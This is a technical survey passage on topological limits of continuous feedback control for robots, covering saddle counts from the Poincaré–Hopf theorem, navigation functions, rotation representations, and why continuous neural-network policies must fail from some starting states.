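The Poincaré–Hopf theorem determines how many stuck equilibria an obstacle course must have. In the plane, the index of an equilibrium is the degree of the velocity field on a small circle around it, which is the number of turns the velocity arrow makes over one trip around the circle. Sinks, which attract from all sides, and sources, which repel on all sides, have index +1. A saddle, which attracts along one line and repels along another, has index −1. *Algorithms and topological invariants for dynamic systems. II. Discrete Structures* (2025) proves that the indices on a closed surface add up to its Euler characteristic.

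In a room with obstacles, the count depends on how the robot moves at the edges. Suppose the velocity points into free space along the wall and around each of N separate obstacles. The velocity then makes one full turn on a trip round the wall, and one on a trip round each obstacle. The turns along the wall must equal the total turns around the obstacles and equilibria inside it. So 1 = N + (sum of the indices), and the indices sum to 1 − N, the Euler characteristic of a disc with N holes.

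The target is a sink with index +1, so the indices of the other equilibria sum to −N. Except in special cases that a slight change to the law would remove, every equilibrium has index +1 or −1, so at least N of the others must be saddles.

With one obstacle, the indices sum to 0, so there must be at least one saddle to cancel the target's index of 1. With three obstacles, the sum is −2, which requires at least three saddles (1 − 3 = −2). If the law also has an unwanted sink, there must be a fourth saddle (1 + 1 − 4 = −2). In a special case, the three saddles can merge into one equilibrium of index −3, but a slight change to the law splits it. A similar count, with different signs, applies to ball-shaped obstacles floating in three-dimensional space, and each obstacle again adds at least one unwanted equilibrium.

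The count determines the minimum number of saddles but not the number of traps. *Avoidance of Concave Obstacles through Rotation of Nonlinear Dynamics* (2023) therefore accepts one stationary point per obstacle, requires it to be a saddle rather than a minimum, and allows no other stationary points.

### Navigation functions

In 1978 Khatib and Le Maitre proposed steering robots downhill on an artificial potential, a function that is low at the target and rises without limit at obstacles. *Autonomous Mobile Robots Controlled by Navigation Functions* (Koditschek, 1989) recounts that researchers who added up the potentials of several obstacles kept finding spurious minima, where the robot stalled. Real motors also could not supply the infinite forces required at the obstacles.

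Koditschek and Rimon accepted the saddles but sought to eliminate local minima away from the target. Their navigation function φ is smooth on the free space, has its only minimum at the target, and reaches its maximum value, 1, on every wall and obstacle boundary. It must also be a Morse function, which means that its matrix of second derivatives is invertible wherever its gradient is zero. The points where the gradient is zero are then isolated, and a robot that follows the negative gradient reaches the target from every starting point except a set of zero volume.

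For a round room with round obstacles, Rimon and Koditschek (1988), in *Exact robot navigation using cost functions*, gave an explicit formula:

φ = γ / (γᵏ + β)^(1/k)

Here γ is the squared distance to the target. The factor β is a product with one term for the wall and one for each obstacle. The wall's term is the squared radius of the room minus the squared distance from the room's centre. An obstacle's term is the squared distance from the obstacle's centre minus its squared radius. So β = 0 and φ = 1 on every boundary, and φ = 0 at the target. The designer chooses the whole number k, and the theorem guarantees that every sufficiently large k works.

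At any point other than the target where the gradient of φ vanishes, kβ∇γ = γ∇β. Since the gradient of γ has length 2√γ, this requires 2kβ = √γ·|∇β|. If k is large, the equation can hold only where β is small, close to a boundary, so raising k pushes all the unwanted equilibria towards the boundaries. For an equilibrium close to an obstacle, Rimon and Koditschek find a direction parallel to the obstacle's surface in which φ falls, so the equilibrium is not a minimum.

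For example, in a room of radius 10 with a pillar of radius 1 at its centre and the target 3 units from the centre, the only unwanted equilibrium is a saddle on the far side of the pillar, in line with the target. It lies 0.23 units from the pillar's surface for k = 10 and 0.02 units for k = 100. Trajectories that start on the straight line from the back of the pillar to the wall fail to reach the target, and all others reach it. Removing this line from the ring-shaped floor leaves a deformed disc, as the basin theorem requires.

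The landscape can also control a robot with mass if the motors apply a force equal to minus the gradient of φ, plus a braking force that opposes the velocity. The total energy, φ plus the kinetic energy, then never increases. Since φ = 1 on every boundary, a robot that starts with total energy below 1 cannot hit anything, and the force stays bounded.

Koditschek and Rimon (1990), in *Robot Navigation Functions on Manifolds with Boundary*, showed that if a smooth, reversible map turns a complicated room into a round one with round obstacles, the formula for the round room gives a navigation function for the complicated one. Rimon and Koditschek (1990), in *Exact robot navigation in geometrically complicated but topologically simple spaces*, built such maps for obstacles made of overlapping star shapes. A star shape has a centre from which a straight line can reach every point of the shape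 without leaving it. The computing effort grows polynomially with the room's geometric complexity but, in the worst case, exponentially with the number of degrees of freedom.

Koditschek reports that smooth navigation functions exist on every compact, connected, smooth state space with boundary, which he and Rimon showed by modifying a construction of Smale's. Therefore, if a path to the target exists, some continuous law succeeds from almost every start, and no smooth memoryless law can do better. This assumes a perfect map and a machine that can push in every direction independently, and Koditschek explicitly excludes carts with steering wheels.

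### When a zero-volume exception matters

Near a saddle, a robot's sideways distance from the line of failing starts grows like e^(λt), where the rate λ depends on the feedback law, so it takes ln(d/δ)/λ seconds to grow from δ to d. If λ = 1 per second and starts are spread evenly up to one metre on either side of the line, about 5 per cent of them need more than three seconds to get one metre away from it, and about 0.005 per cent need more than ten. This delay is harmless for a warehouse robot without a deadline. Random disturbances also help. *Stochastic Artificial Potentials for Online Safe Navigation* (2017) proves that a robot following noisy but unbiased estimates of a navigation function's gradient converges to a saddle with probability zero.

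The car with constant forward speed cannot wait. It has only limited time to steer clear before it reaches the obstacle, so the starting states from which it fails fill a strip and not just a line. A deadline has the same effect.

In practice, a system may also often start from a state where the law fails. A pendulum that must swing upright usually starts at rest, hanging down, and many simple laws apply no torque there, so it stays there. The designer can move the failing starts elsewhere but cannot remove them. A constant sensor error does not remove them either, because the law is still continuous in the true state. A varying error can push the robot back towards the saddle as fast as it escapes.

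The unwanted equilibrium may also be stable rather than a saddle. Consider a robot that heads straight for the target and slides along any obstacle it meets. It stops where the obstacle's surface is perpendicular to the line to the target. If the surface there curves away more sharply than a circle centred on the target, a small sideways step brings the robot closer to the target, and it continues round the obstacle. If the surface is flatter than that circle, the same step takes the robot further from the target, and it slides back. A flat wall perpendicular to the line of approach therefore traps the robot from every start where the wall hides the target, and these starts fill a region of positive volume.

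*Real-Time Sensor-Based Feedback Control for Obstacle Avoidance in Unknown Environments* (2024) illustrates the difference with two convex obstacles. The robot gets around the strongly curved one to the target, but behind the flat one it converges to the unwanted equilibrium, as it does behind a non-convex obstacle. *A Smooth Penalty-Based Feedback Law for Reactive Obstacle Avoidance with Convergence Guarantees* (2025) also classifies unwanted equilibria by comparing the curvatures of the obstacle and the landscape's level lines.

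*Navigation in Unknown Environments Using Safety Velocity Cones* (2020) proves almost-global convergence among round obstacles, with one unstable equilibrium on each obstacle, on the side directly opposite the target. Elongated obstacles are harder to navigate. *Navigation of a Quadratic Potential with Ellipsoidal Obstacles* (2019) generated random worlds in which the geometric condition for an uncorrected navigation function might fail, and fewer runs reached the target as the number of obstacles grew. Correcting for the obstacles' shape kept performance high even with many obstacles.

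So a guarantee of convergence from almost every starting state is sound only if all of the law's unwanted equilibria are known to be saddles or sources. Continuity forces unwanted equilibria to exist under a trained network, but training alone does not ensure that they are unstable.

### Keeping away from danger without a target

The index count still restricts a robot that has no target and only has to stay out of danger. de Sa and Ames (2026), in *Topological Obstructions to the Existence of Control Barrier Functions*, prove that if a continuous velocity field points inwards or along the boundary at every boundary point of a compact region, and the region's Euler characteristic is not zero, the field vanishes somewhere in the region. They first handle fields that point strictly inwards. For fields that run along the boundary at some points, they add a small inward push, find an equilibrium,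 and let the push shrink to zero.

A point moves in the plane at speed 1, and a continuous memoryless law sets its direction. No such law can keep the point in a disc, whose Euler characteristic is 1, because the point would have to stop somewhere. In a ring, whose Euler characteristic is 0, the point can stay inside by circling the hole. A disc with three holes has Euler characteristic −2, and again no such law can keep the point inside.

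Kvalheim and Koditschek (2021), in *Necessary conditions for feedback stabilization and safety*, turned the idea into a test for whether a continuous law can make a dangerous set repelling. They call a region savable if, under some continuous law with unique motions, every state that starts in the region or on its edge moves immediately into the interior and stays there. If a savable region is bounded and has a nonzero Euler characteristic, then for every sufficiently small velocity field X, the machine must be able to produce the velocity X(x) at some state x in the region. The proof is similar to Brockett's but uses the Poincaré–Hopf theorem instead of Brouwer's.

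Their example is a robot with the shopping cart's equations and a camera fixed to it. To film an experiment at the origin, it must face within 90 degrees of the origin and keep between a smallest and a largest distance from it. It must also avoid n obstacles, with n at least 1. Turning the robot to face the origin exactly shrinks the region of allowed states continuously to a ring with n further holes, so the region has Euler characteristic −n. Because this is nonzero and the robot, like the shopping cart, can never slide sideways, no continuous memoryless law can make the edge of the region repelling, even though the task sets no destination.

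The condition requires the robot to move away from any obstacle it touches, which is stronger than requiring it to avoid collisions. A robot that never moves hits nothing, and its constant zero command is continuous, but if it is touching an obstacle, a small disturbance can push it into the obstacle. De Sa and Ames also treat the weaker requirement that the robot stay in the region, which matters for safety filters, programs that correct a policy's unsafe commands. *Lifting Safety Through Reduced-Order Model Architectures* (2026) applies the Poincaré–Hopf theorem to a related practice, in which engineers design a safe law for a simplified model and then carry it over to the full machine. It derives topological obstructions to this step for machines with too few independent commands.

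### Rotations and unwinding

Several published attitude controllers appeared to contradict the theorem on rotations. Bhat and Bernstein traced the apparent contradiction to the coordinates. For example, a body turning about a fixed axis might have angle θ, angular velocity ω and control torque u = −aθ − cω, where a and c are positive constants. If θ and ω are treated as real numbers, this torque brings every initial state to θ = 0 and ω = 0. But θ = 0 and θ = 4π are the same physical orientation. If the body is at rest at the target with θ = 4π, the controller turns it back through two full revolutions before it comes to rest where it began. Bhat and Bernstein call this behavior unwinding, which wastes fuel and can shake a spacecraft.

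In three dimensions, engineers often describe orientation by a unit quaternion q, which is four numbers whose squares add up to 1. For a turn by an angle α about a unit vector a, the first number is cos(α/2) and the other three are the components of sin(α/2)a. Adding a full turn to α leaves the orientation unchanged but reverses the sign of all four numbers, so q and −q represent the same orientation.

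The controller that Bhat and Bernstein examine applies a damping torque and a second torque that depends on the last three components of q. It makes q = 1 (first component 1, the others 0) asymptotically stable, but q = −1, which represents the same orientation, is an unstable equilibrium. The controller's Lyapunov function is 0 at q = 1 and 4 at q = −1. A body at rest 10 degrees from the target turns back 10 degrees if its quaternion is near 1, but turns 350 degrees the other way if its quaternion is near −1. The target orientation is therefore not even stable for the physical body.

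Always choosing the sign of q that makes its first number positive prevents unwinding. However, the command then jumps when the body is half a turn from the target, because the first number is zero there and the two signs are equally good. A continuous law that gives the same command for q and −q avoids both problems, but the theorem still applies to it, so it fails to reach the target from some starting orientations. For instance, a designer can use the function a₁(1 − R₁₁) + a₂(1 − R₂₂) + a₃(1 − R₃₃), where a₁, a₂ and a₃ are distinct positive weights and the Rᵢᵢ are the diagonal entries of the rotation matrix. Moving downhill on this function leads to the target from almost every orientation, but there are three unwanted equilibria, which are the half-turns about the three coordinate axes.

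### Rotation representations in learned policies

Which of these defects a continuous network has depends on how its input represents the rotation. If it receives the rotation matrix, its command is continuous on SO(3) and the controller fails from some initial orientations. If it receives quaternions of either sign, it may cause unwinding, unless training makes its output equal for q and −q. If software fixes the quaternion's sign first, the input jumps at half a turn, and the command can jump too.

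Quaternions remain common in learned attitude control. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies for Underactuated Satellite Attitude Control* (2025) uses them rather than three Euler angles because Euler angles lose one direction of turning at certain orientations (gimbal lock). In *Olympus* (2025), a trained policy rights a jumping four-legged robot in flight, taking as input the quaternion of the rotation between the robot's actual and desired orientations.

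Evidence on which input works best is mixed. *Quadrotor Morpho-Transition* (2025) reports that a policy for a shape-changing quadrotor needed the full rotation matrix. With quaternions, the policy did not transfer from simulation to the real robot. The paper attributes this to the network having to learn that q and −q represent the same orientation. *Learning and Optimization with 3D Orientations* (2025) found no such disadvantage in two simulated tasks, turning a frame to a desired orientation and flying a quadrotor through a flip. Policies with quaternions or rotation matrices learned faster and more consistently than those with other representations, and did better from random starting orientations.

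The sign may explain the difference. The simulator in the second study computed the motion with rotation matrices and converted the orientation for the policy. If such a conversion always picks the same sign for the same orientation, the policy never receives an ambiguous input, but software on a real robot may supply either sign.

A network that outputs an orientation, for example as a target for a lower-level controller, has a similar problem if it uses quaternions. No continuous rule can assign a single quaternion to each orientation, because a quaternion that varies continuously through a full turn ends with the opposite sign. A network that must cover every orientation therefore has to jump somewhere or get some orientations wrong. Rotation matrices avoid this problem, and the network only needs to output the first two columns, or six numbers, because the third column is their cross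 product. But a network's raw outputs seldom form an exact rotation matrix, so a further step has to make the columns perpendicular and of length 1. That step fails if the two columns are parallel or one of them is zero.

*A Primer on SO(3) Action Representations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes the same trade-off for rotation matrices, which are smooth and unique but need this correction. It compares representations for policies that output orientations, using three common training algorithms, because earlier recommendations came mostly from supervised tasks such as estimating a rotation from data. A smooth representation removes the jumps caused by the coordinates, but the obstruction on SO(3) remains because it does not depend on the representation.

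## Neural networks as controllers: what approximation theorems leave out, 1989 to 2026

The obstructions described so far hold for every continuous feedback law, and so for every standard network. The approximation theorems of 1989 seem to point the other way. In that year Cybenko and, independently, Hornik, Stinchcombe and White proved that networks with a single hidden layer can come as close as desired to any continuous function. Such a network computes

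f(x) = c₀ + c₁σ(a₁·x + b₁) + … + cₙσ(aₙ·x + bₙ)

where σ is the activation, n is the number of hidden units, and training sets the other constants. Sontag and Sussmann (1997), in *Mathematical Theory of Neural Networks*, note that the result requires little of σ except that it is not a polynomial. The theorems suggest that one hidden layer is enough for any controller, but Sontag and Sussmann call this very misleading.

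### Uniform closeness and closeness on average

The theorems guarantee that, for any continuous function g on a closed and bounded set of states and any tolerance ε > 0, some network stays within ε of g at every state in the set. This is enough for many control tasks. Suppose g is a continuous law that stabilises the target, with Lyapunov function V. Outside any small region around the target, V decreases at some minimum rate, and a small error in the command changes that rate only slightly. If ε is small enough, V still decreases there when the network replaces g, so the state reaches the region.

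For a function with jumps, the theorems guarantee only that some network makes the average error small. The largest error of a continuous network near a jump is always at least half the jump's height. Suppose g jumps at a state p, with limit a from one side and limit b from the other, and a continuous function f stays within e of g on both sides. As the state approaches p from the first side, f tends to f(p) and g tends to a, so f(p) is within e of a. By the same argument from the other side, f(p) is within e of b. The jump's height, which is the distance between a and b, is therefore at most 2e.

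Suppose the ideal law on the road steers at −1 for y < 0 and at +1 for y > 0, and a continuous policy replaces the jump with a ramp of slope k. The largest error is 1 for every k. The average error over positions from −1 to 1 is 1/(2k), which is 0.05 for k = 10 and 0.005 for k = 100. A training loss that averages over states can therefore approach zero while the command at the centre remains wrong.

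A controller that gives wrong commands only in a thin region can still fail from a large set of starting states. In Sontag's example with one state variable, the good commands lie inside two parabolas. A law that jumps from u = −1 to u = +1 at x = 1.5 brings the state to the target at 0 from every start. If a ramp of width δ replaces the jump, the command passes through every value between −1 and +1. Near x = 1.5, commands between about −0.29 and 0.29 move the state away from the target. The ramp therefore contains an equilibrium, at about 1.5 + 0.15δ, that attracts states from both sides, and every trajectory that starts above 1.5 gets stuck there. If δ = 0.001, the average error in the command over positions from 0 to 3 is less than 0.0002, yet the controller fails from half of the starts in that range.

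Sontag and Sussmann describe the same danger in the plane. An approximation can be poor in a thin ring around the target, and if the velocity there points outwards, no trajectory that starts outside the ring can reach the target.

A small average error is weak evidence that a controller works. Angelov and Georgiev (2020), in *On Learning a Control System without Continuous Feedback*, trained networks on the nonholonomic integrator, which no continuous memoryless law can stabilise. A numerical solver supplied 5,000 trajectories of 70 steps each, with starting coordinates between 0 and 1. A ReLU network with four hidden layers learned to predict the solver's first command from the starting position. On test trajectories, the network's command took the system to a point that was, on average, 0.0129 from the solver's next point. Angelov and Georgiev consider this error acceptable because it is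 about the size of the time step, 1/70, but that is also as far as a command of size 1 moves each of the first two coordinates in one step.

Predicting several steps proved harder, so they added a recurrent network that generates a whole trajectory from its starting point. Its average errors were 0.015 to 0.026 early in the trajectory and below 0.004 over the last 20 steps. These figures measure how closely the networks imitate the solver, not whether a closed loop reaches the target from every start.

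### Two hidden layers of units that can jump

A threshold unit outputs 0 if its input is negative and 1 otherwise, so the output of a network built from such units can jump. Sontag (1992), in *Feedback stabilization using two-hidden-layer nets*, proved that two hidden layers of threshold units can stabilise nonlinear control systems, but one hidden layer in general cannot.

The precise theorem, which also appears in Sontag's report *Analysis and Regulation of Nonlinear Systems*, concerns discrete-time systems x(t+1) = P(x(t), u(t)), where P is smooth enough. A machine whose controller updates its command at fixed intervals is one example. Sontag assumes that a linear law stabilises the target locally and that, from every starting state, some sequence of commands brings the system to the target. Then, for any closed and bounded set of starting states, some network with two hidden layers of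 threshold units stabilises the target from all of them. For some systems and some sets of starting states, no network with one hidden layer of threshold or tanh units does so. In the examples that Sontag and Sussmann describe, every one-layer network leaves the closed loop with a periodic orbit that never reaches the target.

In the plane, a second hidden layer helps because it allows a jump to begin at one point of a line and end at another. A network with one hidden layer cannot do this, because each of its threshold units jumps by the same amount along the whole length of a straight line.

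For example, let the desired function be 1 inside a square and 0 outside. Across the line through the top side, this function jumps by 1 along that side and does not jump beyond the corners. The network's jump across the line is a constant c, except at isolated points where other units' lines cross it. Its error must therefore reach at least |1 − c|/2 near the top side and |c|/2 beyond the corners, and one of these is at least 1/4 for every c. A second layer solves the problem. Four units in the first layer compute which side of each edge the state lies on, and a unit in the second outputs 1 only if the state is on the inner side of all four. Such a network can assign a separate command to each of many regions.

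Sontag explains the difference by distinguishing direct problems, which require approximating a given continuous function, from inverse problems, which require finding an input that makes a given continuous function produce a desired output. Control is an inverse problem because the physics determines the outcome of each command, and the controller must find a command that gives the right outcome.

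An inverse can jump even if the original function is continuous. The tip of a pointer at angle θ is at (cos θ, sin θ), which varies continuously with θ. But if the angle must lie between −π and π, any rule that recovers it from the tip's position jumps at (−1, 0). Robots solve problems of this kind whenever they compute joint angles from a desired hand position.

Sontag and Sussmann divide stabilisation problems into three levels. Some have continuous solutions, like the trolley on a rail. Others need a jump, which one hidden layer of discontinuous units can provide. In the example with one state variable, a single threshold unit that switches at x = 1.5 is enough. The hardest problems need two hidden layers. Sontag and Sussmann suggest that one-layer networks did well in early experiments because almost all of these used feedback linearisable systems, which become linear after a change of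 variables and commands and so have continuous stabilising laws.

Threshold units are hard to train by gradient descent because their slope is zero everywhere except at the jump. Engineers therefore use smooth substitutes such as tanh(γs), which approaches a jump from −1 to 1 as γ grows but remains continuous.

### How many starts a steep network loses

In practice, much depends on how many starting positions fail when the network is steep but continuous. Suppose the car obeys dx/dt = 1 and dy/dt = ky, with ky clipped to the range from −1 to 1. The front of the obstacle is at distance D and extends from y = −w to y = w.

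By symmetry, it is enough to consider y₀ > 0. As long as y is below 1/k, it grows as y₀e^(kt), so it reaches 1/k at time t₁ = ln(1/(ky₀))/k. From then on the car moves sideways at full speed, and it draws level with the obstacle at y = 1/k + D − t₁. It collides if this is less than w, which means that t₁ is greater than D − w + 1/k. Solving for y₀ gives the colliding band:

|y₀| < (1/k)·e^(−k(D − w) − 1)

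The formula requires D > w, because otherwise a car starting at the centre hits the obstacle even with full steering. It also requires 1/k < w. If the ramp is wider than that, a car at the edge of the band is still on the ramp when it reaches the obstacle, and the band is instead |y₀| < we^(−kD).

The table uses D = 1 metre and w = 0.5 metres, with starting positions spread evenly from one metre left of the centre to one metre right.

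| Steepness k (per metre) | Half-width of the colliding band (metres) | Average number of runs per collision |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.068 | 15 |
| 5 | 0.0060 | 170 |
| 10 | 0.00025 | 4,000 |
| 20 | 8 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.2 million |
| 100 | 7 × 10⁻²⁵ | 1.4 × 10²⁴ |

With k = 100, the whole band is about a billionth as wide as a proton, so random testing would not find it. But a car that starts exactly at y = 0 collides for every k, and a simulation that always starts the car on the centre line will show the failure immediately. The table also assumes perfect sensors, but measurement noise can keep pushing a car back towards the centre.

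No policy with Lipschitz constant k and commands between −1 and 1 can have a narrower band of colliding starts than the clipped law if it passes the obstacle on both sides. Under any such policy, two runs that arrive exactly at the obstacle's two edges end a distance 2w apart. While they are a distance d apart, their commands differ by at most the smaller of kd and 2, so they separate no faster than that. Mirror-image runs under the clipped law separate at exactly this maximum rate, so the two runs under any other policy must start at least as far apart. Every start between them leads to a collision because the runs cannot cross.

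*Expressivity and Statistical Trade-offs in Diffusion Policy Learning* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about steepness for diffusion policies, which generate a command by gradually transforming random noise. A learned function called the drift guides the transformation. The paper proves that these policies can approximate deterministic policies arbitrarily well as the permitted Lipschitz constant of the drift grows.

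### The cost of smoothness constraints

Much recent work makes policies less steep, because trained policies often react so strongly to small changes in their input that the robot jitters. *Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies* (2026) uses the term "Lipschitz-constrained" for policies with a limit on their Lipschitz constant. On the road, lowering the limit from 10 to 5 widens the smallest possible band from 0.25 to 6 millimetres on each side of the centre, and lowering it to 2 widens it to 68 millimetres.

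Training often uses a penalty instead of a fixed limit. If the policy outputs a probability distribution over commands, a common penalty is the squared gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to the observation. For a Gaussian with mean μ(x) and fixed standard deviation s, the expected penalty is the squared slope of μ divided by s². A ramp from −1 to 1 with slope k is 2/k wide, so the squared slope integrates to 2k across the road. The total penalty is therefore proportional to k and is concentrated on the ramp, where the command switches from one side to the other.

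Kwak and Hwang (2026), in *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States*, acknowledge that a single limit for the whole state space can rule out the optimal policy. Their method penalises both the difference between the current command and a prediction of it from the previous state, and sudden changes in how the command varies over time.

Kwak and Hwang tested their method on six simulated tasks with two standard reinforcement-learning algorithms, PPO and SAC. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the method with PPO reduced a measure of oscillation by about 90 per cent, but the average return (the total reward in a run) fell from 2,902 to 2,691. They attribute the loss to excessive smoothing where the robot must change its command quickly. The evidence for a loss is weak, though, because the standard deviations were around 1,000 and the return rose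 slightly with SAC. On Walker, a two-legged robot, the method raised the return with both algorithms.

In one of the six tasks, swinging a pendulum upright, no continuous law can stabilise the target from every start. With PPO, the unsmoothed policy had the best average return on this task, −169, while the four smoothing methods scored between −179 and −238. But with SAC, all five scores lay between −145 and −150. We cannot tell from these scores whether smoothing enlarged the set of starts that fail, because a thin set has little effect on an average over random starts.

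Kobayashi and Yamanaka (2026), in *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing*, smooth the policy only locally. They compare the command at a state with the command at a random nearby state, which differs in each coordinate by no more than the system moves in one time step. If the car updates its command every 0.05 seconds and moves sideways at one metre per second, the penalty compares commands across the dividing line only from states within 5 centimetres of it. A local penalty allows strong steering elsewhere on the road but still discourages an abrupt change at the line.

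On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot that earns reward mainly for speed, stronger smoothing by this method gave steadier commands and lower returns. On a real four-legged robot, it reduced joint movement and energy use, and the robot followed its velocity commands about as accurately as before. When Kobayashi and Yamanaka removed the pauses between commands and doubled the sideways speed, the robot fell with the unsmoothed policy but stayed upright with the smoothed one. Smoothing is useful when jitter is the main problem. None of these experiments included an obstacle that the robot could pass on either side, a situation in which the same constraint increases the number of collisions.

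### Convergence theorems and the jumps they allow

Theorems about trained controllers often exclude jumps by assumption. In *Semiglobal Optimal Feedback Stabilization of Autonomous Systems via Deep Neural Network Approximation* (2021), Kunisch and Walter prove that network controllers can stabilise a system and converge to an optimal law as the approximation improves. They assume that the optimal law is continuously differentiable on a ball large enough to contain the trajectories they consider, so the theorem does not cover any task that requires a jump there.

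Chen and Dang (2026), in *Convergence of Neural Network Policies for Risk–Reward Optimization*, allow the optimal law to be discontinuous in a system with one state variable, random disturbances and a finite number of decision times. At each decision time, the optimally controlled state must have zero probability of lying on a discontinuity. The state must also stay within fixed bounds, and the system's updates and the objective must be continuous. Under these and some further technical conditions, a large enough network with enough training data achieves a value arbitrarily close to the optimum, with probability arbitrarily close to 1.

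The main difficulty is that the network's commands determine the states it later receives as input. Chen and Dang enclose the optimal law's jumps in open sets that the optimally controlled state is very unlikely to enter. The law is continuous outside these sets, so a large enough network can approximate it uniformly there. If the network-controlled state is close to the optimal state at one decision time, it rarely enters these sets, so the network's command is usually close to the optimal one. Because the state updates are continuous, the two states remain close at the next decision time. Repeating this argument covers the whole finite horizon.

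Finite decision times also explain why this theorem is compatible with the stuck equilibrium near x = 1.5 in Sontag's example. In continuous time, every state coming from above has to cross the ramp. If the controller holds each command for a tenth of a second, a state at 1.5 moves by about 0.2 under u = +1, so it usually steps over a ramp 0.001 wide without the controller measuring a state on it.

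Suppose a random gust with a continuous distribution first pushes the car sideways. The car then has zero probability of being exactly on the dividing line, as the theorem requires. The theorem guarantees only the average result over all gusts, not the safety of every run, so it allows a band of positions from which the car collides, as long as the band's contribution to the average tends to zero. If there is no gust and the car always starts on the line, the theorem's condition fails.

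Chen and Dang tested their theory on a retirement account of one million Australian dollars over 30 years. The retiree withdraws between 35,000 and 60,000 dollars a year and divides the rest between a risky and a safe investment. The optimal withdrawal jumps between low and high amounts as wealth changes. As the networks grew, to at most two hidden layers of five units each, their results came closer to an independently computed optimum, and the learned withdrawals closely matched the optimal ones.

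The theorem assumes that training finds the best possible weights, but Chen and Dang acknowledge that gradient methods may stop at worse ones.

### Which policy heads can jump

A continuous network can still produce a command that jumps if its policy head, the final step that turns the network's outputs into a command, selects among alternatives. The simplest head uses the output directly, perhaps after clipping it, so the command cannot jump. Many reinforcement-learning policies output the mean and spread of a Gaussian distribution. Kobayashi and Yamanaka note that engineers often use the mean as the command when they want a deterministic policy. The mean is a continuous function of the state, so this command cannot jump either.

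Choosing the highest-scoring action from a finite list can make the command jump. If the only actions are −1 and +1, the car can never steer straight ahead, and the command jumps where the two scores are equal. If the policy averages the actions, weighted by their probabilities, the command is again continuous and passes through zero. Similarly, when several separate networks, called experts, each propose a command, a hard gate that selects one expert can make the command jump, but a soft gate that blends their commands keeps it continuous.

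A mixture of Gaussians can give high probability to both left and right. At a tie, its mean command is straight ahead, but its mode, the most probable command, can jump from one side to the other. For two components with equal standard deviation s, the jump requires their means to be more than 2s apart, so with means of −1 and +1, s must be less than 1. Otherwise the mixture has only one peak, which moves continuously as the weights change. This leaves open whether training keeps the two components apart and what happens when the policy samples its command at random.

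Another kind of head learns an energy E(x, u), a number for each pair of state and command, and chooses the u with the lowest energy. For example, E(y, u) = (u² − 1)² − yu is smooth, but its minimiser jumps from about −1 to about +1 as y passes through zero. Whether the policy's command also jumps depends on how the policy searches for the minimum. If it takes a fixed number of gradient steps from a fixed starting command, and the gradient of E is continuous, the final command is a continuous function of the state because each step is continuous.

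| Policy head | Command sent to the machine | Can the command jump? |
|---|---|---|
| Direct output | The network's output, possibly clipped | No |
| Gaussian mean | The mean of the distribution | No |
| Argmax over discrete actions | The action with the highest score | Yes, where the highest scores tie |
| Mode of a mixture | The most probable command | Yes, if the mixture has separate peaks |
| Hard-gated experts | The command of the selected expert | Yes, where the gate switches between experts that disagree |
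| Minimiser of a learned energy | The command with the lowest energy | Yes, if separate minima tie and the search finds the lowest |

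## Time-varying and discontinuous feedback, 1980 to 1999, and its weakness to noise

A policy head that selects among alternatives lets the command jump. Control theorists developed discontinuous laws long before anyone trained such heads. They also got around the impossibility theorems with continuous laws that depend on time as well as state. A standard network can represent such a law if it receives a clock signal, such as the sine and cosine of time, as an extra input.

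### Continuous laws with a clock

Sontag and Sussmann proved in 1980 that every controllable system with one state variable and one command has a continuous stabilising law u = k(t, x). The example with the two parabolas illustrates their idea. There, u = −1 works for every x between 0 and 2, and u = +1 works for every x above 1, but a fixed ramp between them traps the states that arrive from above.

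The ramp can also move, however. Suppose it is 0.1 wide, and its centre slides from 1.8 down to 1.2 at a speed of 0.5, then returns to 1.8 within a hundredth of a second. A state above the ramp moves down at a speed of at least 1, so it catches up with the ramp and follows it. When the ramp returns, it sweeps over the state and pushes it back by less than 0.001. The state is then below the ramp, where u = −1, and it moves down faster than the ramp does. Sontag likewise describes the general construction as having a bad region that moves slowly in one direction and quickly in the other.

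Coron proved a much more general theorem in 1992 for driftless systems, which stand still when all commands are zero. The velocity of such a system is u₁f₁(x) + … + uₘfₘ(x), where each fᵢ is the direction in which one command moves the state. Alternating small moves along two of these directions, forwards and then backwards, can produce a net movement in a new direction, called their Lie bracket, as in the cart's parallel parking. If the original directions and their repeated brackets together span all directions at every state except possibly the target, then for every period T there is a smooth law that repeats every T seconds and makes the target globally asymptotically stable. Coron, Praly and Teel (1995), in *Feedback Stabilization of Nonlinear Systems*, state this theorem and note that it does not extend to all systems with drift. Sussmann gave an example of a controllable system that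 no continuous law, even one that varies with time, stabilises from every starting state.

Pomet published a method for writing down such laws in 1992, and it works for the nonholonomic integrator after a change of variable. Let v = (x₃ + x₁x₂)/2, which gives dv/dt = x₁u₂. Then define

ρ = x₂² + v², w = x₁ + ρ cos t, s = x₂ + x₁v

and set

u₁ = ρ sin t − w, u₂ = −s(1 + 2w cos t)

The function V = w² + ρ is positive everywhere except at the target, and along every motion

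dV/dt = −2w² − 2s²(1 + 2w cos t)²

V can stay constant only if w and s both stay zero. In that case u₂ = 0, so x₂ and v are constant and x₁ = −ρ cos t. Then s = x₂ − ρv cos t, which stays zero only if x₂ and v are zero. V keeps decreasing along every other motion, so the system converges to the target from every starting point. Brockett's theorem does not rule this out because the clock never comes to rest.

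Under this law, x₁ swings back and forth as long as x₃ is off target. The law moves x₂ in response, so (x₁, x₂) traces small loops that gradually correct x₃. Near the target the loops are tiny, and v, averaged over one period, shrinks at a rate of only about v⁵/4. Starting from x₁ = x₂ = 0 and x₃ = 0.2, the system takes about 42 hours to halve x₃ and more than three years to reduce it to 0.02.

No law with a finite Lipschitz constant L can converge exponentially here. Suppose that the command is zero at the target and that every nearby start satisfies |x(t)| ≤ C|x(0)|e^(−λt). Then x₃ changes at a rate of at most |x||u|, which is at most L|x|². From the start (0, 0, ε), x₃ can therefore change by at most LC²ε²/(2λ). For small ε this is less than ε, so x₃ cannot converge to zero. A standard network with a clock input has the same limitation. Laws that are infinitely steep at the target can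 converge exponentially, because they can make the swings proportional to the square root of x₃ and the enclosed area proportional to x₃. *Design of Homogeneous Time-Varying Stabilizing Control Laws for Driftless Controllable Systems* constructs laws of this type that are smooth away from the target and have exponential convergence.

Making a feedback law depend on time can also compensate for a missing measurement. In the system dx/dt = u, a controller that measures only x² cannot determine which side of the target x is on. Coron and his co-authors report that a continuous law with memory can stabilise this system if it also depends on time, but not otherwise.

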